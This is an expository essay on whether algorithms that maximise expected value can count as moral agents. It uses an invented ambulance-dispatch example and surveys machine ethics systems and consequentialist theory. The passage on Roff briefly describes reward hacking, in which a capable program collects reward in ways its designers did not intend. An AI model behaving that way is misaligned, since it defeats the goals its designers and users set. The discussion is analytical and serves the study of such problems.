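# Whether algorithms that maximise expected outcomes can be evaluated as moral agents

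## What it means to judge something as a moral agent

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could make morally significant choices, and of whether a machine could ever be a moral agent, the kind of thing that can deserve praise or blame. Some machines run a procedure, here called a maximiser, that lists the available options, estimates what each would lead to, and selects the one with the highest expected value (roughly, the value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are). Consequentialism, a major tradition in moral philosophy, holds that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. A maximiser therefore looks a lot like a consequentialist deciding what to do, though philosophers disagree about how far the similarity extends.

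An emergency service has one free ambulance and two patients who seem to need it. An algorithm that maximises expected outcomes sends the ambulance to one of them, and the other dies. It later emerges that the patient who got the ambulance would have recovered without it. Did the algorithm do something wrong, did it malfunction, or did it just have bad luck?

A malfunction is the easiest of these to check, because engineers can go through the records and see whether the program ran as its designers intended. If its estimates were reasonable given what the callers said, and its arithmetic was correct, then "bad luck" seems roughly right. But this does little to show whether the algorithm can be judged as a moral agent, because people have bad luck too. Other people could still sensibly praise or criticise the conduct of a human dispatcher who made the same unlucky choice, but it is much less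 clear that they could sensibly praise or criticise the algorithm's.

### Three things to assess

Ordinary talk runs together three assessments of a decision like this one.

- The option. Sending the ambulance to that address was the right thing to do, or it wasn't.
- The procedure. Over thousands of calls, this algorithm may be a better or worse thing to have in use than some other algorithm, or than a human dispatcher.
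- Whoever decides. A dispatcher can deserve praise for a careful decision and blame for a careless one.

The verdict on an act can differ from the verdict on the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry gives the example of Alice, who meets a runaway teenager asking for money to get home. She reasonably believes that a bus ticket will help, so she buys one, but the bus has a freak accident that kills the runaway. Some utilitarians (the best-known consequentialists) accept that buying the ticket was wrong because it turned out terribly, but say that Alice deserves no blame because her motives were good and she couldn't have foreseen the crash. They call this blameless wrongdoing. Whether or not they are right about the ticket, the term makes sense only if we judge the act and Alice separately. An agent can also behave badly while picking the right option, as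 when a dispatcher sends an ambulance to his cousin's street out of favouritism and happens to save the more urgent patient.

Alice clearly made a decision. We can assess the maximiser's option and the procedure that selected it, but it is unclear whether anything made a decision as Alice did.

Many things cause harm without being moral agents. A cyclist might be hit by a tree that a storm brings down, by a car whose faulty brake fails, or by a driver who has heard her brake grinding for a month and done nothing about it. The storm didn't choose anything and nobody was using it, so there is little to say beyond that its effects were bad. The brake can be judged by a standard, because brakes are meant to stop cars, but the sensible response is to replace it, and resenting it would be a mistake. Only the driver is open to blame. So a thing can fail to meet a standard that applies to it without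 being a candidate for blame, and a sceptic about moral machines would say that this is true of an algorithm that maximises expected outcomes, however complex it is.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about, and morally responsible if it is answerable for its conduct, so that it can deserve praise or blame. Tognazzini (2013) complains in *Responsibility* that the vocabulary is slippery, because being responsible, taking responsibility and having responsibilities are different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry describes two ways to have causal responsibility without moral responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome while lacking the capacities that moral responsibility requires. Someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion can cause one, but may well not be to blame for it. The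 person at the switch is a candidate for blame who has a good excuse on this occasion, while the child isn't yet a candidate at all. Storms and brakes aren't candidates either, and never will be. The dispute about maximisers is over whether they can be candidates for blame, so finding a good excuse for one unlucky dispatch wouldn't resolve it.

*No Such Thing as Accident* (2015) argues against the conventional view, on which one first works out the causes and then asks which of them, if any, also bears moral responsibility. There is also some evidence that people don't follow this order when they assign blame. Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, tested whether people's judgements of causality, controllability and foreseeability predicted how much they blamed the actors in one such case, and only the ratings of causal impact did. This is a single study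 of a single case, and how people assign blame doesn't settle who deserves it. Still, it gives some reason to be suspicious of the reaction "the algorithm killed her", which may rest only on the algorithm's causal role.

Luck complicates moral judgement even when everyone involved is human. Suppose two drivers each ignore a grinding brake, and one hits a cyclist while the other gets home safely. Wolf (2013), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, asks whether people who cause serious harm deserve the same judgement as people who avoided causing as much harm only by luck. In the discussions she has witnessed, only a few people hold without qualification that the unlucky driver is more blameworthy, and most tend to reject the idea. If the majority is right, the death of the second patient doesn't by itself count against the maximiser. It would only be evidence of an existing fault in how the maximiser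 chose, and one would still have to ask whether that fault was a mechanical defect, like the brake's, or a blameworthy failing, like the driver's.

### What a moral agent is

Philosophers call anything that is a candidate for the driver's kind of blame a "moral agent", but they define the term differently. Semler (2025) reviews several definitions in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Haksar defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they are accountable, have moral duties, and are open to praise and blame. He doesn't say whether a moral agent needs all of these features or only some. Watson emphasises competence, saying that moral agents can, to a significant extent, "act effectively and competently in moral matters". He also describes them as autonomous and accountable, but leaves it unclear whether those features are part of moral agency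 or only necessary for competence. Semler himself defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, or roughly, an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions.

In the ambulance case, whether the dispatch algorithm counts as a moral agent depends on which criterion is emphasised. If competence is enough, an algorithm with an excellent record might already qualify, or come close. If a moral agent must have duties, the case is much weaker, because the duty to send ambulances sensibly seems to fall on the emergency service and not on its software. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* links duties to accountability by definition, so that anything subject to moral standards is answerable under them. If a moral agent must act from moral reasons, the record alone can't establish that the algorithm is one,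 since good results might have other causes.

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, combines these elements into what he calls the standard conception. On this conception, moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; other people expect them to keep to moral standards; and they are responsible for their actions and accountable for the consequences. He treats responsibility as following from the other two features, because we hold people responsible on the grounds that they can act morally and that we expect them to. Brey thinks only rational adult humans fit the standard conception, which excludes young children, animals and inanimate objects.

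Some philosophers use the term much more broadly. Powers and Johnson, whose view Brey reports, count a speed bump as a moral agent because it has a function its designer intended, enforces a moral rule and affects people. Brey objects that this obscures important differences between humans and artefacts. Another problem is that if a speed bump is a moral agent then so is a maximiser, but we still don't know whether the maximiser could do wrong in the way the negligent driver did.

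The stricter sense is therefore the useful one, and Semler's version of it is the most compact. A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act, such as the pain it would cause. Semler notes that toddlers act but aren't moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Neither being human nor being conscious is part of the definition. Many philosophers think that consciousness is necessary for moral agency, but Semler argues that it isn't.

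### Why consequentialism raises the question

The simplest form of consequentialism judges each act by its own consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates this as the claim that an act is morally right if and only if the total good it produces for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than it would be for any incompatible act available to the agent on that occasion. Other forms judge an act by the consequences of something related to it, such as a general rule or the motive behind the act, but the simplest form is the closest to what a maximiser does.

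For the classic utilitarian, the wrong in breaking a promise lies in the future effects on other people. The promise itself has no direct weight, and in the simple version of the theory neither does the motive of the person who broke it. A machine seems able to meet this standard, since an ambulance arrives just as fast whether software or a person sent it. People who think the rightness of an act depends on the will behind it have an easy reason to leave machines out of the discussion. Act consequentialists don't seem to have one, because they evaluate only the option chosen.

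Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the consequences of actions. It concludes that building a robot with consequentialist ethics seems practical, but finds it much harder to think how to build one based on duty or virtue ethics. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes consequentialism as inherently algorithmic, citing a program by Anderson and colleagues that computes the right action under hedonistic act utilitarianism, which treats pleasure as the only good and pain as the only bad. The article adds that a machine would do such calculations more reliably and impartially than people.

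The program shows that software can carry out a consequentialist calculation, but even absurd theories can be consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, which counts as consequentialist on a broad definition because it makes rightness depend only on consequences. Similarly, a maximiser's value function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome, could count lives saved or goats in Texas, and the selection step would be identical. So a maximiser's structural likeness to consequentialism doesn't by itself show that it has anything to do with morality.

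The consequentialist definition also compares acts "available to the agent" without specifying which things are agents. A storm that puts out a forest fire has good consequences, but no consequentialist would say that the storm acted rightly. The theory provides a standard for judging an agent's acts, so whether a machine is an agent has to be established separately from whether its results are good.

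### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. His definition of robots includes software as well as hardware. Writers on machine ethics often cite this classification.

- Ethical impact agents have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it encourages its owner to be on time for appointments. So are Qatar's robot camel jockeys, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders.
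- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations in their design, typically about safety or security. Planes have devices that warn pilots when the ground is near, and cash machines check that the customer has the funds.
- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's illustration comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before acting.
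- Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements across many situations, and have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

"Ethical" in these names doesn't mean good. Moor counts a computer that sends spam because of a virus as an implicit unethical agent.

How a maximiser is classified depends on what it counts and how its designers set it up. One that maximises a delivery firm's profit is an ethical impact agent because it affects people. If its designers also rule out routes past a school at closing time, it is an implicit ethical agent as well; Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows a single machine to be of more than one kind. The ambulance maximiser has a stronger claim to being an explicit ethical agent, because its value function represents something morally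 important and it uses that function in every decision. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says that the example of an explicit agent in Moor's original 2006 paper is a machine "using formal methods to estimate utility", which is close to a description of a maximiser.

Other parts of the literature suggest a worse fit. Moor's explicit agents deal with a variety of situations and work out conflicts between principles, whereas the dispatch algorithm deals with one kind of situation, and its designers settled any conflict when they chose the numbers. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) calls a system explicitly ethical if it considers right and wrong as part of its decision making. A maximiser compares numbers, and the dispute is largely over whether that counts as considering what is right. But Moor asks only that an explicit agent have general principles "or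 at least act as if it had" them, and he grants that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. On balance, the ambulance maximiser probably belongs at the low end of the explicit kind.

Differences in how demanding the standard is also explain a disagreement about how far machines have come. Moor thought in 2009 that a sophisticated explicit ethical robot was still futuristic. A contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) held that engineers had arguably already built an explicit ethical robot that was "minimally ethical", though still very far from being a full ethical agent.

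Being an explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, wouldn't make the maximiser a moral agent in the stricter sense. Moor says that explicit agents can be thought of as acting *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it, which sounds very much like acting for moral reasons. But he also says that robots that aren't full ethical agents would be only causally responsible for what they do. *Specifying Agent Ethics* likewise places responsibility on the developer or deployer. So on Moor's account, explicit agents seem to have one part of moral agency, something like acting for moral reasons, without the other part, moral responsibility. He doesn't explain whether that combination is stable. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, complain that he never defines what a moral agent is. His full agents have the features of adult humans, but listing those features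 doesn't show which of them moral agency requires.

Moor advises repairing or reprogramming a robot that malfunctions, so that it acts better in future. People treat the faulty brake this way, and the advice suits an algorithm that has broken down. The ambulance maximiser, however, ran exactly as its designers intended. If they came to think it was a bad procedure to use, they could still change its estimates or its value function, but that would leave open whether the algorithm itself had done anything wrong.

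## How an algorithm selects the option with the best expected outcome

A maximiser starts with a list of options and, for each option, a list of the outcomes it might lead to. Each outcome has a probability and a number from the value function. The rest is arithmetic. For each option, the program multiplies the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the option's expected value, or EV:

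$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a) \times v(o)$$

For each option *a*, the program multiplies the value of each possible outcome *o*, written *v(o)*, by the probability of that outcome if the program selects the option, written *p(o | a)*, and adds the results. It then selects the option with the highest total. If two options tie, it needs another rule, such as referring the choice to a person.

The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because an expected value is an average over many imagined repetitions and may not be a possible result of any one of them. A coin toss that pays £2 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of £1, but no single toss pays £1.

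The inputs can go wrong in different ways. If a sensible option is missing from the list, the program can't select it, however good it would have been. If a probability is wrong, people can find this out, at least in principle, by comparing the program's estimates with what happened over many cases. They can't check the value function like this, because records show what happened and not how good it was. Somebody has to decide that. (Nobody can list every option and every outcome in practice, which is a problem for human consequentialists too.)

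### One ambulance and two calls

The following case and its numbers are invented. An emergency service has one free ambulance and two calls. One call is about a lone patient, who has a 0.9 chance of surviving if the ambulance goes to her. The other is about a car crash with two victims. If the ambulance goes there, the crew has a 0.5 chance of saving both and will otherwise save neither. Anyone the ambulance doesn't reach will die. The value function is the number of lives saved.

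- Lone patient: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9
- Crash: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.0

So the algorithm sends the ambulance to the crash. It would do the same if the value function counted deaths as negative numbers instead. Going to the lone patient would then score −2.1 and going to the crash −2.0, so the crash would still score higher by 0.1.

That lead is small. If the chance of saving the crash victims is *p*, the crash has an expected value of 2*p*, which beats 0.9 only when *p* is above 0.45. Below that, the algorithm sends the ambulance to the lone patient. An estimate based on a short phone call could easily be wrong by more than 0.05. But the algorithm outputs only an address, which doesn't show whether the winning option led by 0.1 lives or by 10.

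A crew sent to the crash would save nobody half the time, whereas they would fail to save the lone patient only one time in ten. If the service cared most about saving at least one person, it would choose the lone patient. The designers could get this result by changing the value function so that saving a second person adds only 0.7, which lowers the expected value of going to the crash to 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85, below the lone patient's 0.9. However, it would be hard to justify to the second victim why saving them should count for less.

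The next two examples keep the same probabilities and change only what the algorithm counts. In the first, a call handler has promised the lone patient that help is coming, and the designers treat a broken promise as equivalent to losing 0.2 lives. Going to the crash breaks the promise whether or not the crew saves anyone there, so the expected value of that option falls by the full 0.2. In the second, a private operator has the algorithm maximise fees, and the operator earns 800 for attending the lone patient and 600 for attending the crash, whoever survives.

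| What the value function counts | Lone patient | Crash | Ambulance goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 0.9 | 1.0 | Crash |
| Lives saved, minus 0.2 for a broken promise | 0.9 | 0.8 | Lone patient |
| Fees | 800 | 600 | Lone patient |

The promise-keeping algorithm and the fee-maximising one send the ambulance to the same address, so an observer couldn't tell which was in use, even though the fee-maximising one chooses the lone patient for a reason unrelated to anyone's welfare. Their choices would differ if there were three crash victims instead of two, with the same 0.5 chance of saving them all. The promise-keeping algorithm would then score the crash at 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and break the promise, while the fee-maximising one would still choose the lone patient, unless the extra victim brought in an extra fee.

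### Systems that researchers have built

The program mentioned earlier that computes the right action under hedonistic act utilitarianism is called Jeremy, presumably after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote of "moral arithmetic". *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how Jeremy works. The user enters an action and the name of a person it would affect, then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be, on a five-point scale, and how likely it is, on a three-point scale. Jeremy converts the first estimate into a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and the second into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone the action affects, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

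Jeremy applies the expected-value formula to rough inputs, which can change the answer. Suppose the chance of saving the two crash victims were 0.4. The exact calculation favours the lone patient, by 0.9 to 0.8. But a user would probably describe a 0.4 chance as "somewhat likely", which Jeremy converts to 0.5, and a 0.9 chance as "very likely", which it converts to 0.8. If saving a life scores 2, and the user enters only the people the ambulance would reach, Jeremy favours the crash victims, by 2.0 to 1.6.

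People supplied every estimate Jeremy used and decided whether to follow its advice. Anderson and colleagues thought a machine might follow hedonistic act utilitarianism better than a person with the same data, partly because it could consider every available action. They still abandoned the theory, pointing out that most ethicists think it conflicts with moral intuition because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

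Their next program, MedEthEx, dealt with patients who refuse a recommended treatment. It was based on W. D. Ross's view that we have several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. MedEthEx learned from ethicists' verdicts which action should take precedence when duties conflict, and four training cases were enough to cover all 18 possible versions of the dilemma. Anderson and colleagues had built one of the best-known utilitarian programs, but they came to doubt utilitarianism, and they didn't think that simply adding up weighted scores for each duty could capture how the duties relate to one another.

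Other researchers kept the method. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that most machine ethics systems either assume that each action's result is certain or maximise expected utility, which is another name for expected value. Their own planner has an act-utilitarian part that maximises expected utility, and unlike the dispatch example, it handles decisions that lead to further decisions.

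Their main example is a dilemma from the philosophical literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away. In each hour that he waits he has a 0.6 chance of dying, so his chance of lasting both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both of them live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies, and a 0.1 chance that both die. Each death scores −10, which gives stealing an expected value of

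(0.6 × 0) + (0.15 × −10) + (0.15 × −10) + (0.1 × −20) = −5.

Waiting is harder to evaluate, because Hal can choose again if he survives the first hour. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the end. In the second hour, waiting is worth 0.6 × −10 = −6 and stealing is worth −5, so stealing is better. Waiting through the first hour is therefore worth (0.6 × −10) + (0.4 × −5) = −8, because Hal's best option if he survives is to steal then. Stealing at once is worth −5, so the utilitarian part ranks it higher. This backwards calculation uses the Bellman equation, which extends the expected-value formula to plans of any length.

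This calculation gives no weight to the theft itself. The planner can represent an objection to stealing as a separate moral theory that treats any chance of theft as a violation. People can rank one theory above another or give them equal rank. When theories rank equally, the planner scores each plan by whether its possible outcomes would give good grounds for regretting the choice, then selects the plan with the lowest score. The planner as a whole therefore doesn't maximise expected outcomes, although part of it does. In a larger version of the case that gave Hal's and Carla's welfare equal rank, the planner chose stealing, with a regret score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the score to 0.237, but the planner still chose stealing. A softer ban that allowed theft with compensation lowered the score to 0.147. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, Hal had to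 stay at home.

Kolker and colleagues think that expected utility alone would be a bad basis for moral decisions, partly because it assumes that a single number can sum up any outcome. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death, which few people believe. Different scores would change how many injuries it takes, but as long as the scores add up, some number of injuries will still be as bad as a death.

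A more recent system did less well by following a utilitarian rule, although the reason is debatable. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five programs in a simulated search and rescue task. (Computer scientists call such programs "agents" without meaning that they are moral agents.) The user assigns the program one victim to rescue, and the program may come across others on the way. The utilitarian program scores each state of the simulation with this formula:

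U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

When another victim is nearby, the program calculates what the score would be just after picking that person up. If this is higher than the current score, it makes the detour.

The other four programs differ in what can alter their route. An "amoral" program pursues the assigned victim. A "deontic" one does the same but avoids hazard zones, because entering them violates a norm. A combined program makes utilitarian detours but also avoids hazards. A "dutiful" program works like the combined program, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five programs on the same 1,000 random maps, each with five victims. A program lost any victim it didn't reach within 45 units of time.

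When hazard zones also slowed the vehicle, the utilitarian program rescued substantially more people than the amoral one, but it completed the fewest assigned rescues of the five programs and took the longest. The dutiful program rescued the most people on average and completed 81.2% of its assigned rescues, compared with 72.6% for the amoral program. In a second round, where hazards added no time, the amoral program completed every assigned rescue, while the utilitarian program completed 63.3% and the dutiful program 81.1%.

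The researchers take this to reveal the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. It does reveal the limits of this rule, but the rule is much cruder than maximising expected value. It uses no probabilities, and it compares the detour with the present situation, not with carrying on towards the assigned victim. A pickup adds 50 points and each unit of time subtracts only one, so most detours pass. If the assigned victim later dies because of the detour, that death comes too late to affect the comparison, though a maximiser that compared whole plans would have counted it. The dutiful program's extra condition represents a commitment, but it also makes the program look further ahead, which may explain some of its advantage.

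### Whether maximising makes a system consequentialist

It seems fair to call Jeremy and the two later systems at least partly utilitarian, since their numbers represent pleasure, deaths and rescues. It is less clear that the method should be called utilitarian regardless of what the numbers represent.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that the method does bring a moral theory with it. She focuses on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can over time. The reward serves as what this report calls the value function. (Engineers use "value function" to mean a prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation.) Roff's argument concerns the logic of the method, which she thinks is almost identical to that of utilitarianism. Whether programs trained this way actually maximise anything is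 a separate question.

She compares a reinforcement learner to a utilitarian. Both evaluate a present act by the future it leads to, and both need a signal of what is good that isn't itself moral, which is pleasure for Bentham's utilitarian and reward for the program. In the program, as in the cruder forms of utilitarianism, maximising is both the ultimate goal and the way of choosing what to do next. She concludes that the program is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian".

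Roff rejects the objection that a utility function is only mathematics. She argues that history suggests its "utility" is the same concept as the "utility" in utilitarianism. Much of reinforcement learning relies on the work of the mathematician Richard Bellman, who drew on the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed with game theory. Their idea of utility, she says, goes back at least to Bentham.

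This reply doesn't seem strong enough. Roff herself says that "utility" first meant happiness and later meant whatever a person prefers, and people can prefer anything. The fee-maximising dispatcher uses the same formula as the life-saving one, but Bentham would have had no reason to approve of the fee-maximising dispatcher. Classical utilitarianism also requires that everyone's pleasure count equally, which the formula does not. A program that maximises its own reward looks, if anything, more like an egoist, and reward isn't pleasure unless something feels it. Roff also writes that the reinforcement learner has no moral sentiments and isn't social by nature, as the utilitarian is supposed to be.

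Roff is more convincing about the people who design these systems. She argues that choosing a reward is a moral choice, even when the designers think of it as a technical one. If the reward reflects only one aspect of the world, the others won't affect what the program chooses. And because more reward is always better, a capable program may find ways to collect it that its designers never intended, which engineers call reward hacking. Roff compares this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people any pleasant experiences they like. If pleasure were all that mattered, they ought to plug themselves in. One remedy she suggests is a program that can have "had enough" reward, instead of always seeking more. These are good reasons to examine what a maximiser counts and to question whether it should be maximising at all, but they don't show that every maximiser is a utilitarian.

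It is also hard to say which consequentialist theory the method would imply. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, point out that consequentialism has many "free variables", settings that the general theory leaves open and about which people have conflicting intuitions. They raise this as a problem for researchers who want to build consequentialist moral machines, and suggest that machine ethics will need help from moral psychology to succeed fully.

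Roff's survey of utilitarianism includes many of these settings. One is whose welfare counts, since some utilitarians include only the people an act affects now, while others include every sentient being, including future ones. Another is how to add welfare up. If a larger total is always better, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a small population of very happy people, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A third is whether the person deciding may give extra weight to family and friends. A fourth is what counts as welfare, which could mean pleasure or getting what one wants.

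The dispatch example relied on unstated choices for most of these settings. It counted lives and gave each the same weight. Suppose it counted years of life instead, and that rescue would give the lone patient another 50 years and each crash victim another 20. Then the lone patient would score 0.9 × 50 = 45 and the crash 0.5 × 40 = 20. Some consequentialists would count years and others would count lives. The algorithm can do either, so using it doesn't commit anyone to one of these views.

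### Writing other moral theories as value functions

Philosophers can turn a moral theory that isn't consequentialist into a ranking of outcomes, so that the act with the top-ranked outcome is always the one the theory requires. This technique, called consequentialising, suggests that a maximiser doesn't have to be a consequentialist of any kind, although Roff might accept the preceding argument and still make the weaker claim that it does.

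The book chapter *Going Algorithmic* traces the project to an observation that the philosopher Jamie Dreier made in 1993. His method is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". In the second row of the dispatch table, this method is used to assign a penalty of 0.2 lives to a consideration that utilitarians usually leave out. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

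Dreier argues that acts have constitutive consequences as well as causal ones. This is his answer to the objection that calling the broken promise a "consequence" stretches the word, because going to the crash is itself breaking the promise and doesn't bring it about later. He gives the example of a woman who practises her badminton serve. Practising makes her fitter, but she may also value the practice itself as part of a good life, and then the fact that she has practised is one of the good things about the outcome. Similarly, if I lie, one consequence is that I have told a lie, though the lying didn't cause it.

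An older alternative, which *Going Algorithmic* credits to Andrew Oldenquist, treats a lie as a causal consequence of moving one's mouth in a certain way. Critics reply that this misdescribes acts. Looking at hidden notes during an exam may be what makes something cheating, but it doesn't cause the cheating as a further event. Most philosophers in this debate now include in an act's outcome everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry describes as standard. Programmers can do this easily by adding an entry to each outcome's description that records whether the service broke a promise.

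A harder problem arises when one person could break a promise to prevent other people from breaking theirs. Suppose that by breaking her promise, P would enable R to keep two of his. If broken promises are equally bad, one is better than two, so P ought to break hers. Many people who believe in keeping promises would say that she must keep it, and that R is responsible for his own promises. Making P's promise more valuable than both of R's doesn't help, because if the roles were reversed, R would have to break his promises so that P could keep hers, which is also the wrong answer. To get both cases right, the theory would need P's promise to be worth more than R's and R's to be worth more than P's.

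Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes. The outcome in which P keeps her promise is better relative to P, and the outcome in which R keeps his is better relative to R. "Better relative to P" describes the outcome's place in P's ranking, not whether she benefits from it. One defence of the idea is that people have a special responsibility for their own conduct. The critic Mark Schroeder thinks "better relative to" someone is a theorist's invention that we have no ordinary grasp of.

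The change is easy to make in software, whatever its philosophical merits. Suppose two ambulance services use the same algorithm, and the first could break one promise so that the second can keep two. If the value function subtracts 0.2 for every broken promise, breaking the promise scores −0.2 and keeping it scores −0.4, so the first service breaks it. If the function subtracts 0.2 only for promises broken by the service running it, the scores are −0.2 and 0, so the first service keeps its promise. The two services then maximise slightly different things, as P and R do.

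### What a single number can't capture

Some moral theories are hard to represent this way. If breaking a promise lowers an outcome's value by a finite amount, saving enough lives can outweigh the duty to keep it, as happened when the crash had three victims. But *Going Algorithmic* notes that to reproduce an absolute ban on murder, the consequentialiser has to give outcomes that contain a murder an infinitely negative value.

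An infinite penalty for murder works well enough if one always knows which acts are murders. But a maximiser multiplies values by probabilities, and any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity. Suppose the designers attach an infinite penalty to killing a bystander. Every ambulance journey has a tiny chance of doing that, so going to the crash and going to the lone patient both score minus infinity, and the algorithm can't choose between them. If it can also leave the ambulance parked without any such risk, it will always choose that. A very large finite penalty avoids this problem, but then the ban isn't absolute. With a penalty of 1,000 lives, an extra one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone on the way to the crash lowers that option's expected value by 0.1 lives. This exactly cancels the crash's advantage over the lone patient, and one more victim at the crash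 would restore it.

Designers can avoid this by not relying on a single number. The combined program in the search and rescue study rejects any detour to a victim in a hazard zone before it considers how much utility the detour would add. Kolker and colleagues' planner can rank a ban on stealing above utility, so that no amount of utility makes up for a theft. Both methods work without infinite values, though they are not pure maximisation.

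A maximiser also can't represent the moral dilemmas that some theories allow, in which every available act is wrong. If it has a finite list of options and finite scores, at least one option is always unbeaten, so the scores can't show that all of them are wrong. Martin Peterson has suggested that a ranking could be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is outranked by another. A value function can't produce this ranking, because it gives each option a number and numbers can't be ordered in a circle. Dreier considers any theory that allows such dilemmas implausible, and if he is right, a maximiser's inability to represent them is not a flaw.

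Common sense also holds that people may often do less than the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with one aspirin and a severe headache who meets a stranger with a mild headache. Taking the aspirin would relieve more pain, but giving it away seems permissible too. Consequentialisers allow for this by using two rankings, one for everybody's good and one for the good of everyone except the person deciding, and they forbid an act only if some alternative beats it on both. A maximiser has one ranking, so it can't represent the permission to do less than the best. But if both acts are permissible, a machine that always takes the better one still does nothing wrong, although it would be a poor guide to what people may do.

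An algorithm that maximises a single expected value has to put everything it considers on one scale, where enough of one thing can generally make up for less of another. This constraint fits some moral theories better than others. It is still compatible with many of them, including those with moderate versions of most of the duties that critics accuse consequentialists of ignoring, and it is equally compatible with maximising fees.

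Programmers with different views of morality could write the same line of code and send the ambulance to the same place, so someone reading the value function might not be able to tell which moral theory lay behind it. A consequentialist could subtract 0.2 for a broken promise because she thinks it makes the outcome worse, and that this is why breaking promises is wrong. Ross held the reverse, that a broken promise is bad only because it is wrong to break it. Dreier regards a theory and its consequentialised version as two ways of writing the same thing, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar isn't a consequentialist, but he consequentialises his theory so that he can apply the mathematics of expected value when information is incomplete.

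## What consequentialism asks of those who decide

A maximiser makes every decision by comparing expected values. Most consequentialists distinguish a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right or wrong whether or not anyone consults it, from a decision procedure, the method by which a person or machine arrives at a choice. They offer consequentialism as a criterion, which leaves open which decision procedure anyone should use. They therefore reject the view that a perfect consequentialist would decide as a maximiser does, and that people fall short only because they are slow and bad at arithmetic.

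### Criterion and procedure

Critics of act utilitarianism used to object that applying it would require working out every consequence of every available act, for everyone and for all time. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such practical objections fail because they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this account of rightness to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers don't calculate forces before they swing. The idea is older than Bales. Bentham didn't expect people to do his moral arithmetic before every moral judgement, and Mill and Sidgwick made similar remarks.

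The consequentialist criterion implies that someone who would get worse results by calculating than by following a simple rule shouldn't calculate. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, says that under consequentialism we should decide in whichever way leads to the best outcome, and that this may mean giving up calculation altogether. Some opponents think that a theory refutes itself if it implies that people shouldn't use it to decide, but a standard can be right even when people do better by not applying it directly. For example, total return is what makes a stock investment good, yet an investor may do better by buying an index fund than by trying to pick the shares with the highest returns.

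R. M. Hare, in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*, held that people should usually follow simple intuitive principles, such as not lying, and save consequentialist reasoning for choosing those principles and resolving conflicts between them. Peter Railton's 1984 article *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who wants to live in the way that does the most good and so doesn't always try to calculate what would do the most good. She usually acts from affection or habit, but would change her ways if she came to think they made things worse overall. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views like Hare's and Railton's "indirect utilitarianism".

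Consequentialists argue that the criterion still has a point even if hardly anyone consults it when deciding, because people can use it to choose between decision procedures and to revise them as they learn more. For example, an ambulance service considering whether to replace its dispatchers' rules of thumb with a maximiser would need to know which method saves more people. The resemblance between the maximiser's formula and the criterion would not by itself be a reason to switch.

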